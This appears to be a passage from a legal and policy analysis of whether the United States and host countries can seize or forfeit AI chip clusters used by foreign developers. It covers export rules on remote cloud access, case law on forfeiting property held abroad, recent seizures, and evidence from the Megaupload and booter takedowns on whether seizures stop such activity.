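The new rule may not cover the same rental from a data centre in the United States. It refers to data centres "wherever located", but suppliers need a licence only for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. A provider that buys chips in California and installs them in Virginia does none of these things, and renting the chips to a customer in China does not obviously change that.

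The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) similarly describes the Commerce Department's aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the department's old position on cloud access but does not entirely overturn it.

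A Chinese developer could apparently rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24, while a Japanese provider would need one to start supplying the same capacity. Concern about enforcement seems to explain this difference better than concern about what the developer will do with the computing power, because American officials can identify and pressure a provider in Virginia much more easily than one in Japan. Other export rules and sanctions could still forbid a particular rental.

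The rule does little for case B for the same reason.

Congress has considered controlling remote access directly. A 2023 bill, the CLOUD AI Act, would have stopped American companies from supporting remote use of certain advanced chips by companies in China. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items as it regulates exports.

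This second bill could matter more for forfeiture than the November rule. If the department required a licence for remote access to chips in Virginia, an unlicensed rental would be an export-control offence involving hardware that American officers could reach. They might then seize the chips under section 4820, though the customs laws on illegal exports still would not apply. If Congress wanted to make the hardware forfeitable, Congress would be wise to say so in the bill, and to say whether an innocent cloud provider could get its chips back.

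### Services that were already running

Many data centres were serving Chinese customers before the rule took effect. Those above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says a data centre that continues without one will "face future export restrictions".

The department's wording suggests that a data centre could lose access to new American chips, which is a milder threat than treating the chips it already has as contraband. A claimant could use the wording to argue that continuing an existing service is not a new transfer, so there is no violation to support a seizure. The argument would be weaker if the data centre added chips or took on another Chinese customer after 19 November.

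Morrison Foerster warns that the rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were legal. In the rule's introduction, the bureau describes existing law as already requiring a licence to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China and the other listed countries, and the meaning of "for" could be disputed. If it covers only chips that those companies buy, a Malaysian data centre that bought its own chips and rented them out was acting lawfully. If it also covers chips that somebody else buys to serve them, some of those deployments may have been illegal from the start.

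The second reading would put much more hardware at risk. Under section 401, chips that have been in a Malaysian data centre since 2024 could be forfeitable if they ever came within reach of the authorities. Their owners would cite the 2009 opinion, and a court might be reluctant to take property from people who had relied on it.

Lenders are already reacting to the uncertainty. Faisal relays a Bloomberg report that four loans to data centre companies with Chinese customers, worth $7.8 billion, are delayed, facing extra checks or missing lenders. In the largest, Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause making the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls, which could let the banks declare a default if it doesn't. As 钛媒体 argues, the United States can change the market without seizing every overseas server if it can make providers afraid to serve the customer. Stan (2026) reports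 in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the department has also threatened import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

### Model weights lose their own control

The Commerce Department gave up a control that might have helped it seize a developer's files, while it tightened control over chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had required a licence for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The department never enforced that framework, and the November rule formally repealed most of it, including the category for model weights.

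If that control had survived, a Chinese developer that trained such a model in Virginia would probably have needed a licence to send the weights to China. Prosecutors could then have argued, as they would for a crate of chips, that the copy on the provider's disks was an item somebody intended to export illegally. Now a model's power alone does not mean that exporting its weights requires a licence.

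A developer on the Entity List might be in a different position, because it cannot receive even ordinary American software without a licence, as the case of the South African flight school showed. Prosecutors could try to apply that rule when a listed developer downloads its own model from an American server. The developer would argue that it was only receiving what it already owned.

### Case D: the cloud customer

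A forfeiture case against a cloud provider's chips would almost certainly fail if the chips were in Virginia, the developer renting them had its headquarters in China, and the provider did not know about the alleged offence. The chips would not have been exported, so the laws on illegal exports would not clearly apply. If prosecutors used a money-laundering claim instead, the provider would have a strong innocent-owner defence. Prosecutors would also have to explain why they needed the chips when the provider was willing to cut off the customer's access.

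A case against the developer's own property could succeed only if prosecutors tied that property to a crime for which the law allows forfeiture. If the developer was under sanctions and had secretly paid from abroad, prosecutors could seek forfeiture of its prepaid cloud credit. Seizing its files would add little unless the developer had kept no other copy.

The government should have the provider preserve the developer's files, get a warrant to copy them, and then ask the provider to close the account. If the provider refused, or the developer kept returning under new names, a sanctions order would forbid the provider from serving the developer. The order would work even for a safety breach, provided the president could justify the emergency that sanctions require.

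If the same American provider supplied the developer from a data centre in Japan, the new rule would give the government a clearer offence. Renting out 1,000 H100s would put the provider over the threshold, and without a licence it could face a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. If a court valued the transaction at $35 million, the value of the chips, the maximum penalty would be $70 million. The provider has money in the United States to pay it, so officials would not need to pursue the machines in Japan. Enforcing the rule would be much harder against a Japanese provider that had no American office and did not plan to buy more American chips.

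## Hardware located in another country

In case E the cluster is in a third country, so the government has to show that the property is within reach. Since 1992 Congress has let American courts hear forfeiture cases against property abroad. A court in Washington may therefore be able to declare that the United States owns the cluster, but only the host country can send officers into the building.

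### The 1992 law and a drug smuggler's bank accounts

American judges long assumed that they could not forfeit property they did not control. In 1815 Justice Story wrote that the property had to be "actually or constructively within the reach of the Court". Control is actual when the government holds the property, and constructive when somebody else holds it but will do what the court orders.

Section 1355(b)(2) of Title 28, passed in 1992, lets the government file a forfeiture case over property in a foreign country either in Washington, D.C., or in any district where some of the conduct behind the forfeiture took place. Senator Alfonse D'Amato, who introduced the wording, explained that foreign governments were sometimes willing to hand over property if the United States first got a court order, but that prosecutors kept having to litigate whether a court could issue one. He evidently had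 cooperative countries in mind. The section also doesn't make any property forfeitable, so it can't substitute for the missing safety statute.

The leading case for a broad reading is the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. All Funds* (2002), usually called *Banco Español*. The case concerned accounts at a Madrid bank that held $4.6 million from the cocaine business of Juan Ramon Matta, who was in an American prison. His wife, Nancy Vasquez-Martinez, admitted that the money came from drugs but argued that an American court had no power over it.

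The court disagreed. It held that the 1992 law gave it jurisdiction, and that Spain's cooperation "determines only the effectiveness" of a forfeiture order. The judges also ruled that the five-year time limit for bringing the case did not run while the money was outside the United States. If the same rule applied to a cluster abroad, the developer could not protect it by waiting for the time limit to expire, although after five years the chips might be worth too little to justify a suit.

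In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Batato* (2016), the government sought to forfeit money that Megaupload and the people behind it held in New Zealand and Hong Kong. Megaupload was a file-storage company that rented servers in Virginia. Two of the three judges followed the D.C. Circuit. They relied partly on another subsection of the 1992 law, which refers to a court "with jurisdiction over a forfeiture action pursuant to subsection (b)". Those words would make little sense if subsection (b) only determined which courthouse prosecutors should use. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2017 (Justice Department brief, 2021).

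### The courts that require control

The Second Circuit had taken a stricter view in *Meza* in 1995, holding that Congress had not meant to abolish the old requirement of control. The government won anyway because British authorities were cooperating under a treaty, according to Reed Smith's *High Seas Vessel Forfeitures Face Constitutional Headwinds*. The test, as quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie, is whether the foreign government acts "essentially as an agent of the United States". The Second Circuit may no longer hold this view. A year after *Meza*, it described the 1992 law as giving courts jurisdiction over property abroad, and the Fourth Circuit thought the Second Circuit might have changed its mind.

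The stricter view now has firmer support in the western states. In *USA v. Nasri* (2024), a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that a court needs at least constructive control of property before it can forfeit it. The case concerned about $1.2 million that Younes Nasri, a Canadian living in Dubai, kept in Liechtenstein. He allegedly helped run a business that sold encrypted BlackBerry phones to criminals. Earlier decisions were based only on what Congress meant, but this panel relied on the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which Congress cannot remove by statute.

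The Ninth Circuit (2025) then withdrew the opinion and ordered oral argument, which it had originally thought unnecessary. In another split decision on 2 September 2026, the court again required at least constructive control, as Law360's *Split 9th Circ. Curbs Foreign Asset Forfeiture Without Control* reported.

According to *In Rem Jurisdiction in Civil Asset Forfeiture Cases*, a defence lawyer's analysis, prosecutors now have to prove that the foreign country froze the property solely at American request, that its courts have upheld the freeze, and that it has given concrete assurances that it will deliver the property after an American judgment. Neither a treaty promising general assistance nor a foreign freeze is enough by itself. If the country can still choose to release the property to local creditors or tax collectors, the American court lacks control.

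The rule also protects people who have never heard of the case. A forfeiture ends everyone's rights in the property, including those of a local bank that lent money against the chips. A physical seizure alerts such people, who may not see a notice on an American government website.

For case E, the government would do best to file in Washington, where *Banco Español* is binding and the 1992 law always allows a case. But the D.C. Circuit noted that Vasquez had raised no constitutional objection. The developer could raise the one that succeeded in *Nasri*, and the Washington courts would have to consider it afresh. A careful prosecutor would therefore secure the host country's cooperation before filing, even in a court that doesn't yet require it.

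The developer might also argue that it had too little to do with the United States. In *Batato* the Fourth Circuit assumed, without deciding, that the minimum-contacts test from *Shaffer* applied. Megaupload's contacts easily met that test because the company had used 525 servers in Virginia, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. A developer that had used machines only in Asia would have a better argument. However, the Supreme Court held in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025) that the Fifth Amendment does not limit federal courts in the same way that the Fourteenth limits state courts. The objection about control is therefore probably a bigger problem for the government.

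### When an absent owner loses the right to be heard

The court used section 2466 of Title 28, a rule called *fugitive disentitlement*, to strike out the claims of the people behind Megaupload. The government then won by default, and they never got to argue that their money was clean.

Judges created the rule for criminals who appealed their convictions while on the run. In *Degen v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to let a court use it in a civil forfeiture without authority from Congress, although the justices were uneasy about a defendant who stayed in Switzerland and filed his legal papers by mail. Congress gave courts that authority in 2000.

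The rule, as set out in Justia's *Fugitive disentitlement* (2021), applies only if there is a warrant or similar process for the person's arrest in a criminal case related to the forfeiture. The person must know about the warrant or process, and must leave the United States, refuse to enter it or otherwise evade the court in order to avoid prosecution. The rule does not apply to someone who is in custody in another country for a crime committed there. Even when every condition is met, the judge can choose to hear the claim.

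Whether someone has ever visited the United States makes no difference. The claimants in *Batato* said they had jobs and families abroad, but the Fourth Circuit held that avoiding prosecution need not be the only or main reason for staying away. It accepted their long fight against extradition as evidence that they were avoiding prosecution. Kim Dotcom had also offered on Twitter to come to the United States in return for bail and money for lawyers and living expenses, which suggested that he was using his absence to bargain.

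An offshore company that faces no criminal charge does not meet the test, because its managers have no warrant or prosecution to avoid. Staying abroad, ignoring a regulator and refusing to pay a fine are not enough. In case E, the developer could hire an American lawyer and contest the forfeiture like any other owner, provided someone was willing to sign the claim and answer the government's questions.

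Prosecutors could change this by charging the managers, if they had evidence of a crime. Even then, the rule applies to a corporation's claim only if the person evading the charges is its majority shareholder or filed the claim for it. If the founder owned 60 per cent of the developer and ignored a warrant, the court could strike out the developer's claim. A developer with no majority shareholder could avoid this by asking a director who faced no charges to sign the claim.

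In the western states, even a fugitive can now insist that the court first establish control of the property. Nasri was a fugitive, and the trial court had struck out his claim to money in Liechtenstein without deciding whether the United States controlled that money.

### A judgment that may change nothing

Megaupload also shows how much power the host country keeps. After the criminal charges in 2012, Hong Kong froze about $60 million and New Zealand about $15 million at American request. New Zealand's courts then repeatedly released money, including millions for Dotcom's lawyers and $170,000 a month for his living expenses. He still received $135,000 a month after the American court ordered the forfeiture, and a New Zealand court barred the American judgment from being registered in New Zealand.

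Judge Henry Floyd, dissenting in *Batato*, thought this made the American order mere advice to a foreign court, which the Constitution does not let federal judges give. The majority answered that the ban on advisory opinions protects judges from being overruled by other branches of the American government, and that the freezes made it likely the two places would honour the order. But the government had conceded that a fugitive's property "may suffer no adverse effect" from a valid order.

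A court that freezes a bank account can still release some of the money. A host court might similarly let an AI developer keep running the cluster so that it can pay its staff, but the training would then continue throughout the lawsuit.

Even an uncollected judgment would warn buyers and lenders that the United States claimed the chips, and would let American officers seize them if they ever arrived at a US port. But a developer that meant to run the machines until they wore out would lose very little.

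### Asking the host to act

Prosecutors usually start with a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, in which two countries agree to help with each other's investigations. Section 981 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code lets a judge issue a seizure warrant that officials can send to another country under such a treaty. The warrant has no force there until that country acts on it.

In practice, diplomacy comes before litigation. *Forfeiture Actions Involving Foreign-Based Property and Persons* (Samuel and Marrero, 1993) advised prosecutors to find out first whether the host country would help. The Justice Department's archived manual page *Forfeiture of Assets Located in Foreign Countries* told them to notify the department's Office of International Affairs in writing before filing.

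Many countries will help seize property only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own law. This requirement is much easier to meet for drug money than for chips, because almost every country bans drug trafficking. A Chinese developer that uses H100s in a third country may be breaking no local law, even if the chips got there in breach of an American rule. A seizure request would have a better chance if it also alleged fraud, such as lying to a supplier about where the servers were going.

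The owner can also surrender the property as part of a deal. The IRS's *International Seizures and Forfeitures* lists voluntary surrender as one way to obtain assets abroad. Vincent Ramos, the head of Nasri's alleged phone business, agreed in a plea bargain to hand over $80 million. But American police had arrested Ramos, and they have no such leverage over the managers in case E.

### What the host's own law allows

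A host country doesn't need an American judgment if its own law lets it take the hardware.

Under Part 5 of the United Kingdom's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, the High Court can take property obtained through unlawful conduct without anyone being convicted, a process called *civil recovery*. The conduct must be criminal under British law, and if it happened abroad, it must have been criminal there too. The power is aimed at what people gain from crime, so it fits smuggled chips, or chips bought with criminal profits, better than a cluster that was bought lawfully and later misused. Customs officers have a separate power to seize goods that people try to export illegally.

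In 2012 the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Perry v Serious Organised Crime Agency* that civil recovery did not extend to property outside the country. Parliament extended it to such property the following year, but only in cases with a connection to the United Kingdom.

The European Union's 2024 directive on asset recovery and confiscation, which member states had to write into national law by November 2026, covers both the proceeds and the instruments of crime. It requires countries to allow confiscation without a conviction in certain cases, such as when a suspect has absconded, but only if criminal proceedings have already begun and could have led to a conviction. The developer in case E would escape this provision because nobody has charged it, which is much the same reason it escapes fugitive disentitlement. Another provision, on unexplained wealth, is aimed at organised crime. The directive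 also covers breaches of EU sanctions, so a host such as Germany could act more easily if the chips were meant for a Russian company under EU sanctions than if their export had broken only an American rule.

Southeast Asian law matters more for AI chips because many alleged smuggling routes run through the region. Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 controls the export and transit of sensitive goods. In July 2025 the government announced that exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through it, required a Malaysian permit. The requirement applies to chips leaving the country, but it does not forbid a foreign developer from using chips that stay in a Malaysian data centre.

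Singapore has a similar law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, but in its best-known server case prosecutors used ordinary fraud law. In February 2025 they charged three men with misleading suppliers about where servers would end up. Because the charge was fraud, prosecutors did not have to treat a breach of American law as a crime in Singapore. Ministers said at the time that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would not tolerate companies that used deception to get around them.

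### A cargo plane, a tanker and 30 servers

Three recent seizures show how differently these powers can work.

| Property | Who seized it | Legal authority for the seizure | Part played by an American court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emtrasur's Boeing 747, in Argentina, 2022 | Argentine authorities | An Argentine judge's order, after a US treaty request | Issued a warrant, then ordered forfeiture |
| The tanker *Skipper*, off Venezuela, 2025 | The US Coast Guard | A US warrant | Issued the warrant |
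| 30 servers in Malaysia, 2026 | Malaysian authorities | Malaysian law | None needed |

The Boeing 747 is the closest match for case E. Mahan Air, an Iranian airline subject to a US export ban, transferred it to the Venezuelan cargo airline Emtrasur without US permission. The alleged offence was therefore one foreign company's transfer of an American product to another, much like the resale of an Nvidia server in Asia.

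The plane landed in Buenos Aires in June 2022. Fuel companies would not refuel it for fear of US sanctions, and when the crew tried to fly to Uruguay for fuel, Uruguay turned the plane back. A judge in Washington issued a seizure warrant in July, and an Argentine judge ordered the plane seized in August. An American court ordered it forfeited in 2023, and it reached Florida in February 2024.

Argentina's help made the forfeiture possible, but getting the plane to the United States took 20 months. In that time, the 5,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples would lose $2.9 million of its value a month, or $58 million in total, about a third of its original price. The fuel companies' refusal suggests a quicker way to interrupt a data centre's work. It also depends on outside suppliers, and an electricity company with American business might be as cautious as an oil company. Unlike the plane,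 though, the cluster would keep working if only its repair company left.

The United States seized the oil tanker *Skipper* in December 2025 without needing a host country's help. The Coast Guard boarded it with a warrant from a judge in Washington. The US government alleged that the ship was part of a network that supported Iran's Revolutionary Guard and Hezbollah. The ship was flying the flag of Guyana, which said that it was not registered there. A ship flying a false flag loses the protection that a flag country normally provides, although lawyers disagree about how far a navy may go beyond boarding such a ship. Venezuela called the seizure piracy.

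Smugglers of AI chips can avoid this risk quite easily. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the 625 servers in a 5,000-chip cluster weigh roughly 81 tonnes without packaging. One large cargo plane could carry them straight to the developer's home country. To intercept them, American officials would need to learn about the flight in advance, and the plane would have to stop in a friendly country to refuel. The South African containers, which were travelling by sea, made such a stop in Singapore.

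In October 2026 Malaysia seized 30 servers worth $12 million. This is the most encouraging of the three cases for a government that wants to act against AI hardware abroad, because the host country seized the machines itself and nobody had to argue about section 1355. But Malaysia also decides what happens to them, and could keep them, sell them or return them to their owner regardless of what the United States prefers. The seizure was also small, at less than a twentieth of the 625 servers in the example.

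### Why a host might refuse

The host may disagree with the American rule. Its ministers may think that export controls exist to protect American companies, or that a data centre which obeys local law should be left alone. They may also worry about investors, because a country that let a foreign government empty one data centre would find it harder to attract others.

Federal law lets the United States share forfeited property with countries that helped to take it, so a host country might receive part of the proceeds of a $175 million cluster. Access to chips is probably a greater incentive to help. Under the licence rules announced in November 2026, a host that ignores smuggling could find it harder to buy American hardware.

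The developer's home government can apply pressure too. After Argentina gave up the Boeing 747, Venezuela closed its airspace to Argentine planes. The United States had asked for the seizure, but Argentina was easier to punish. A small country that trades heavily with China would have to consider the risk of similar retaliation before unplugging a Chinese developer's servers.

Retaliation could also fall on American property. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government freeze or seize the property of people and organisations that help carry out foreign measures it considers discriminatory. Russia went further after Western sanctions forced leasing companies to end their contracts with its airlines in 2022. It let the airlines re-register and keep flying hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft that were within its reach, although the leasing companies had broken no Russian law.

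American companies own data centres all over the world and cannot move them. A government that wanted to retaliate could make almost the same argument as the United States, that the owner is offshore, has broken a local rule on AI or privacy, and has nothing but its machines within reach of a local court. Italy could never collect its fine from Clearview, but it would have had more options if Clearview had kept its servers in Italy.

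This is a reason for restraint, though it doesn't rule out every seizure. Taking smuggled goods with the host country's consent is ordinary law enforcement and would be hard to present as an attack on foreign investment. Taking a lawfully bought cluster because its owner broke an American safety rule would set a precedent that could hurt American cloud companies.

### When a foreign state owns the chips

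Governments and their investment funds are also buying AI hardware, and their property has special protection. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign states from most civil lawsuits. The main exception is for commercial activity, and courts decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at what the state does, not why. Renting out computing time is commercial even if the state wants the income for defence, but running its own weapons simulations is not. The Act also gives military property additional protection.

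The Act also covers companies in which a state directly owns a majority of the shares, but under *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), it does not cover those companies' subsidiaries. If a government owned an investment fund, the fund owned a technology company, and the company owned the chips, the technology company probably could not claim immunity for itself.

When the chips are in a third country, that country's immunity rules determine whether its officers can take them. Many countries distinguish between commercial and government property in a similar way. Emtrasur belonged to the Venezuelan state but was flying commercial cargo, and Argentina handed over the airline's plane. By contrast, when a court in Ghana detained an Argentine warship in 2012 for one of Argentina's creditors, an international tribunal ordered the ship's release within weeks.

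### Case E: a willing host

If the 5,000 chips were smuggled out of the United States and now run in a Malaysian data centre, their illegal export makes them forfeitable under section 401. The 1992 law lets the government bring its case in Washington.

The government should speak to Malaysia first. Malaysian officers could seize the servers if local law allowed it, or a Malaysian court could freeze them at American request. Either way, the order should stop anyone from using or moving the machines. If Malaysia also promised to hand the servers over after a judgment, prosecutors would have a good answer to an objection based on *Nasri*. The two countries could then agree to sell the hardware in Malaysia and divide the money, instead of flying 81 tonnes of ageing servers across the Pacific.

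The American case may be unnecessary if Malaysia can confiscate the servers itself. It is most useful when the host country can freeze property but needs a foreign judgment before it can transfer ownership, the situation Senator D'Amato described.

If the chips came straight from Taiwan and never entered the United States, the government would have to rely on section 4820, despite the doubts about subsection (j). If the only complaint was a missing safety test, no American statute would make the chips forfeitable, even if Malaysia cooperated. Malaysia could still act under a safety law of its own.

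### Case E: an unwilling host

If the host country refuses to help, the United States may still win in court, at least in Washington, but it will not get the racks, so the third premise fails. Prosecutors could file anyway to warn buyers and lenders, or in the hope that a later host government would be more helpful. Filing would also give the developer a chance to establish in the D.C. Circuit that the Constitution requires control of the property.

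Measures against companies would probably achieve more. The government could put the data centre on an export blacklist, and sanctions could make banks and suppliers avoid it. These measures do not depend on a foreign police force, although they may take much longer to affect a cluster that already has all its chips.

### Case E: a state-owned cluster

If the host government owns the chips and rents them to the developer, the United States would be asking that government to confiscate its own property. A commercial exception to sovereign immunity might let an American judge hear the case, but it would not provide officers to enforce a ruling in the host country. The United States could more realistically ask the host to end the rental and keep its chips.

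If the developer's home government owns the cluster, a host country willing to seize it could do so only if the host's courts treated the cluster's work as commercial. A cluster that rents capacity to private companies would probably qualify, but one run by a defence ministry would not. Many clusters will do both kinds of work, and the host would have to decide which use counts while the owner's government pressed for the machines' return.

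## Whether seizing infrastructure stops the activity

The fifth premise is that, if Malaysia agrees to seize the 5,000 smuggled chips in case E, losing them would make the developer stop, or at least discourage others.

Nobody seems to have studied what an AI developer does after losing a cluster, probably because no government is known to have seized one that was running. The nearest evidence comes from police action against file-sharing sites and services that sell cyberattacks.

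### Film sales after Megaupload

When US prosecutors shut down Megaupload in January 2012, its users could have moved to another file-sharing site. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) tests whether some of them began paying for films instead, using three major studios' weekly figures for digital sales and rentals in 12 countries. It compares countries where Megaupload had been popular, such as Spain, with those where it had been less popular, such as the United States. In December 2011, nearly 17 per cent of internet users in Spain had visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with under 2 per cent in the United States.

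After the Megaupload shutdown, sales rose more in the countries that had used the site most. Danaher and Smith estimate that the shutdown raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent over the next 18 weeks. They found no such pattern when they ran the same test a year later, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely.

The shutdown therefore changed what some people did for at least four months, even though they had alternatives. But the extra sales were small compared with the number of people who lost access, and the data stop after 18 weeks.

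It is also hard to say how much of the effect came from seizing the infrastructure. Prosecutors charged Megaupload's managers and froze its money at the same time, and agents left its Virginia servers in their racks. Several competing sites changed their policies after the shutdown, so the estimate also includes the effect of those changes.

### Attack services that came back within days

A *booter* is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic. Prices start at a few dollars a month. Police have repeatedly seized booters' domain names, the web addresses where customers find them.

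In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues counted attacks by running decoy machines that attackers mistake for vulnerable servers. They used the long-term trend and the time of year to calculate how many attacks to expect each week, then looked for shortfalls after police operations. In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues used similar methods and several more data sources to study a larger police campaign that began in December 2022.

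| Operation | What police did | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Closed Webstresser, the largest booter | 21% | 3 weeks |
| December 2018 | Seized 15 domains and arrested three operators | 32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022 | Seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| May 2023 | Seized 13 domains belonging to 11 booters | No clear fall | – |

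Of the 48 booters in the December 2022 operation, 25 returned under new domain names, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 came back, with a median delay of 42 hours. Even the six-week drop in attacks may be an overestimate, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway.

The seizures hurt the individual businesses. The 23 other booters from the first wave never returned, and those that came back attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits. But new booters filled the gap, and the two largest, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about the research, therefore describes the aim as "ensuring the market never feels stable again" rather than destroying it.

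Search advertisements were one of the cheapest measures and worked about as well as the raids. For about six months from December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought ads warning young people that these attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while it ran, although attacks on American ones kept rising.

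### What carries over to AI

Domain names are cheap, and booter operators got faster at replacing them. Among the nine booters that police seized twice, the median time between registering a new domain and getting the site running again was one hour.

Nobody can replace 625 AI servers in an hour, and the supply chain for AI chips is much narrower than the market for domain names. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need. A developer that has lost its chips must find a seller willing to break the rules or deceive one that isn't. Governments therefore have a chance to prolong the effect of a seizure by watching for the developer's next order.

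Renting chips is much faster than buying them. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, 5,000 H100s cost about $9 million a month. If the developer can find a cloud company willing to rent to it, it may be able to resume work within days.

In another respect, an AI developer can recover more easily than a booter. A developer training a model for its own use does not have to win back customers, as a returning booter does. It needs only its files, and it can copy a large model's weights to another country in under half an hour.

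### How many chips the authorities catch

The most detailed estimate of smuggling comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its central estimate is that 660,000 *H100-equivalents* (chips measured by their computing power relative to an H100) were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

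Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways and combined the results. It first added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. It based the second estimate on the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their orders.

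Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Chips can also be untracked without being illegal. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Some of these probably belong to small companies that have done nothing wrong.

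The seizures in the US chip cases are tiny by comparison. They include 728 H200s in New Jersey, 50 in the Florida case, and perhaps 80 H100s in the ten supercomputers that officers stopped, assuming eight in each. That makes about 858 chips, which can be counted together because an H200 has the same processing speed as an H100.

| Compared with | Number | US seizures as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled to China, low estimate | 290,000 | 0.30% |
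| Smuggled to China, central estimate | 660,000 | 0.13% |
| Smuggled to China, high estimate | 1.6 million | 0.05% |
| Chips unaccounted for worldwide | About 1 million | 0.09% |

The total leaves out some older A100s and any seizures that officials never announced. But even if the true total were ten times higher, it would be only about 1.3 per cent of the central estimate. Investigators know about far more smuggling than they stop because, as Epoch AI points out, catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments of chips that are already gone.

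These shares matter if the aim is to limit how much computing power China has. They are much less useful for judging the effect on a single developer, which might own only 5,000 chips. A seizure that barely affects the national supply could still put one company out of business.

### Why the same seizure matters less each year

Chip production is growing so quickly that any fixed number of seized chips soon becomes a smaller share of the total. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped TPU chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is the equivalent of nearly 22,000 H100s a day, so Broadcom took less than six hours to ship as much computing power as the whole cluster in case B.

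Developers also need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. If a seizure took four-fifths of a developer's chips, efficiency would have to rise fivefold to make up for the loss, which would take about 11 months at that rate. The developer could then train the same model on its remaining chips, provided it had access to the latest methods.

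Recent leading models may also have needed less computing power than outsiders assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A forfeiture clause with the 10^26 threshold common in US bills would not have covered those models.

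The cost of using a model is falling even faster. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If the number of chips fell at the same rate, a service that needs 5,000 H100s today would need about 385 a year from now. That probably overstates the drop, because some of the savings come from newer chips and lower prices.

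Smaller clusters are also harder to find. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. They put the limit for satellite detection at 10 megawatts, based on a software test that missed all four of the smaller data centres in its sample.

Large clusters will still matter to a company that wants to build the best model, because its rivals benefit from better algorithms too. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Seizure is therefore better suited to slowing a frontier developer than to permanently keeping a particular dangerous ability out of reach.

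### Stopping a training run

Seizing a cluster will interrupt any training on it. How long the interruption lasts depends on whether the developer has saved its work and can get more chips.

A case in Malaysia shows how portable AI training can be. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers had flown there in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build AI models in Malaysian data centres and take them back to China. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) reports that they were renting the servers.

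If Malaysia had seized those servers halfway through training, the engineers would have had to find others, but they could have kept their data and any saved copies of the models. A seizure a day after they flew home would have hurt only the servers' owner.

A seizure could delay a training run by several months if the developer owned its chips and no cloud company would serve it. If the developer could rent replacements immediately, the delay might be only a few days. Before seizing a cluster, officials should warn the main cloud companies and chip suppliers, ideally without alerting the developer.

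### Stopping a service

A company that offers a chatbot to the public needs working chips constantly, so its customers would notice a seizure at once, and some might not return. The booters lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors, which suggests that an interruption can do lasting damage even when a service comes back quickly, although their customers also had reason to fear the police.

After a seizure, a company may find it easier to restore a model's service than to resume a large training run, because it can run the model for a small number of users on relatively few chips. If it has published the model's weights, other people can run the model on their own machines, and seizing the company's cluster will not stop them.

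The interruption would also affect other businesses. When police closed Webstresser, several smaller booters disappeared too, and Collier and colleagues think these had been reselling Webstresser's attacks. Legitimate customers, such as a hospital or software company that had built a product on the developer's model, would be cut off in the same way.

Seizure is a fast way to interrupt a service, but probably not a reliable way to end one.

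### Would the threat make owners police their customers?

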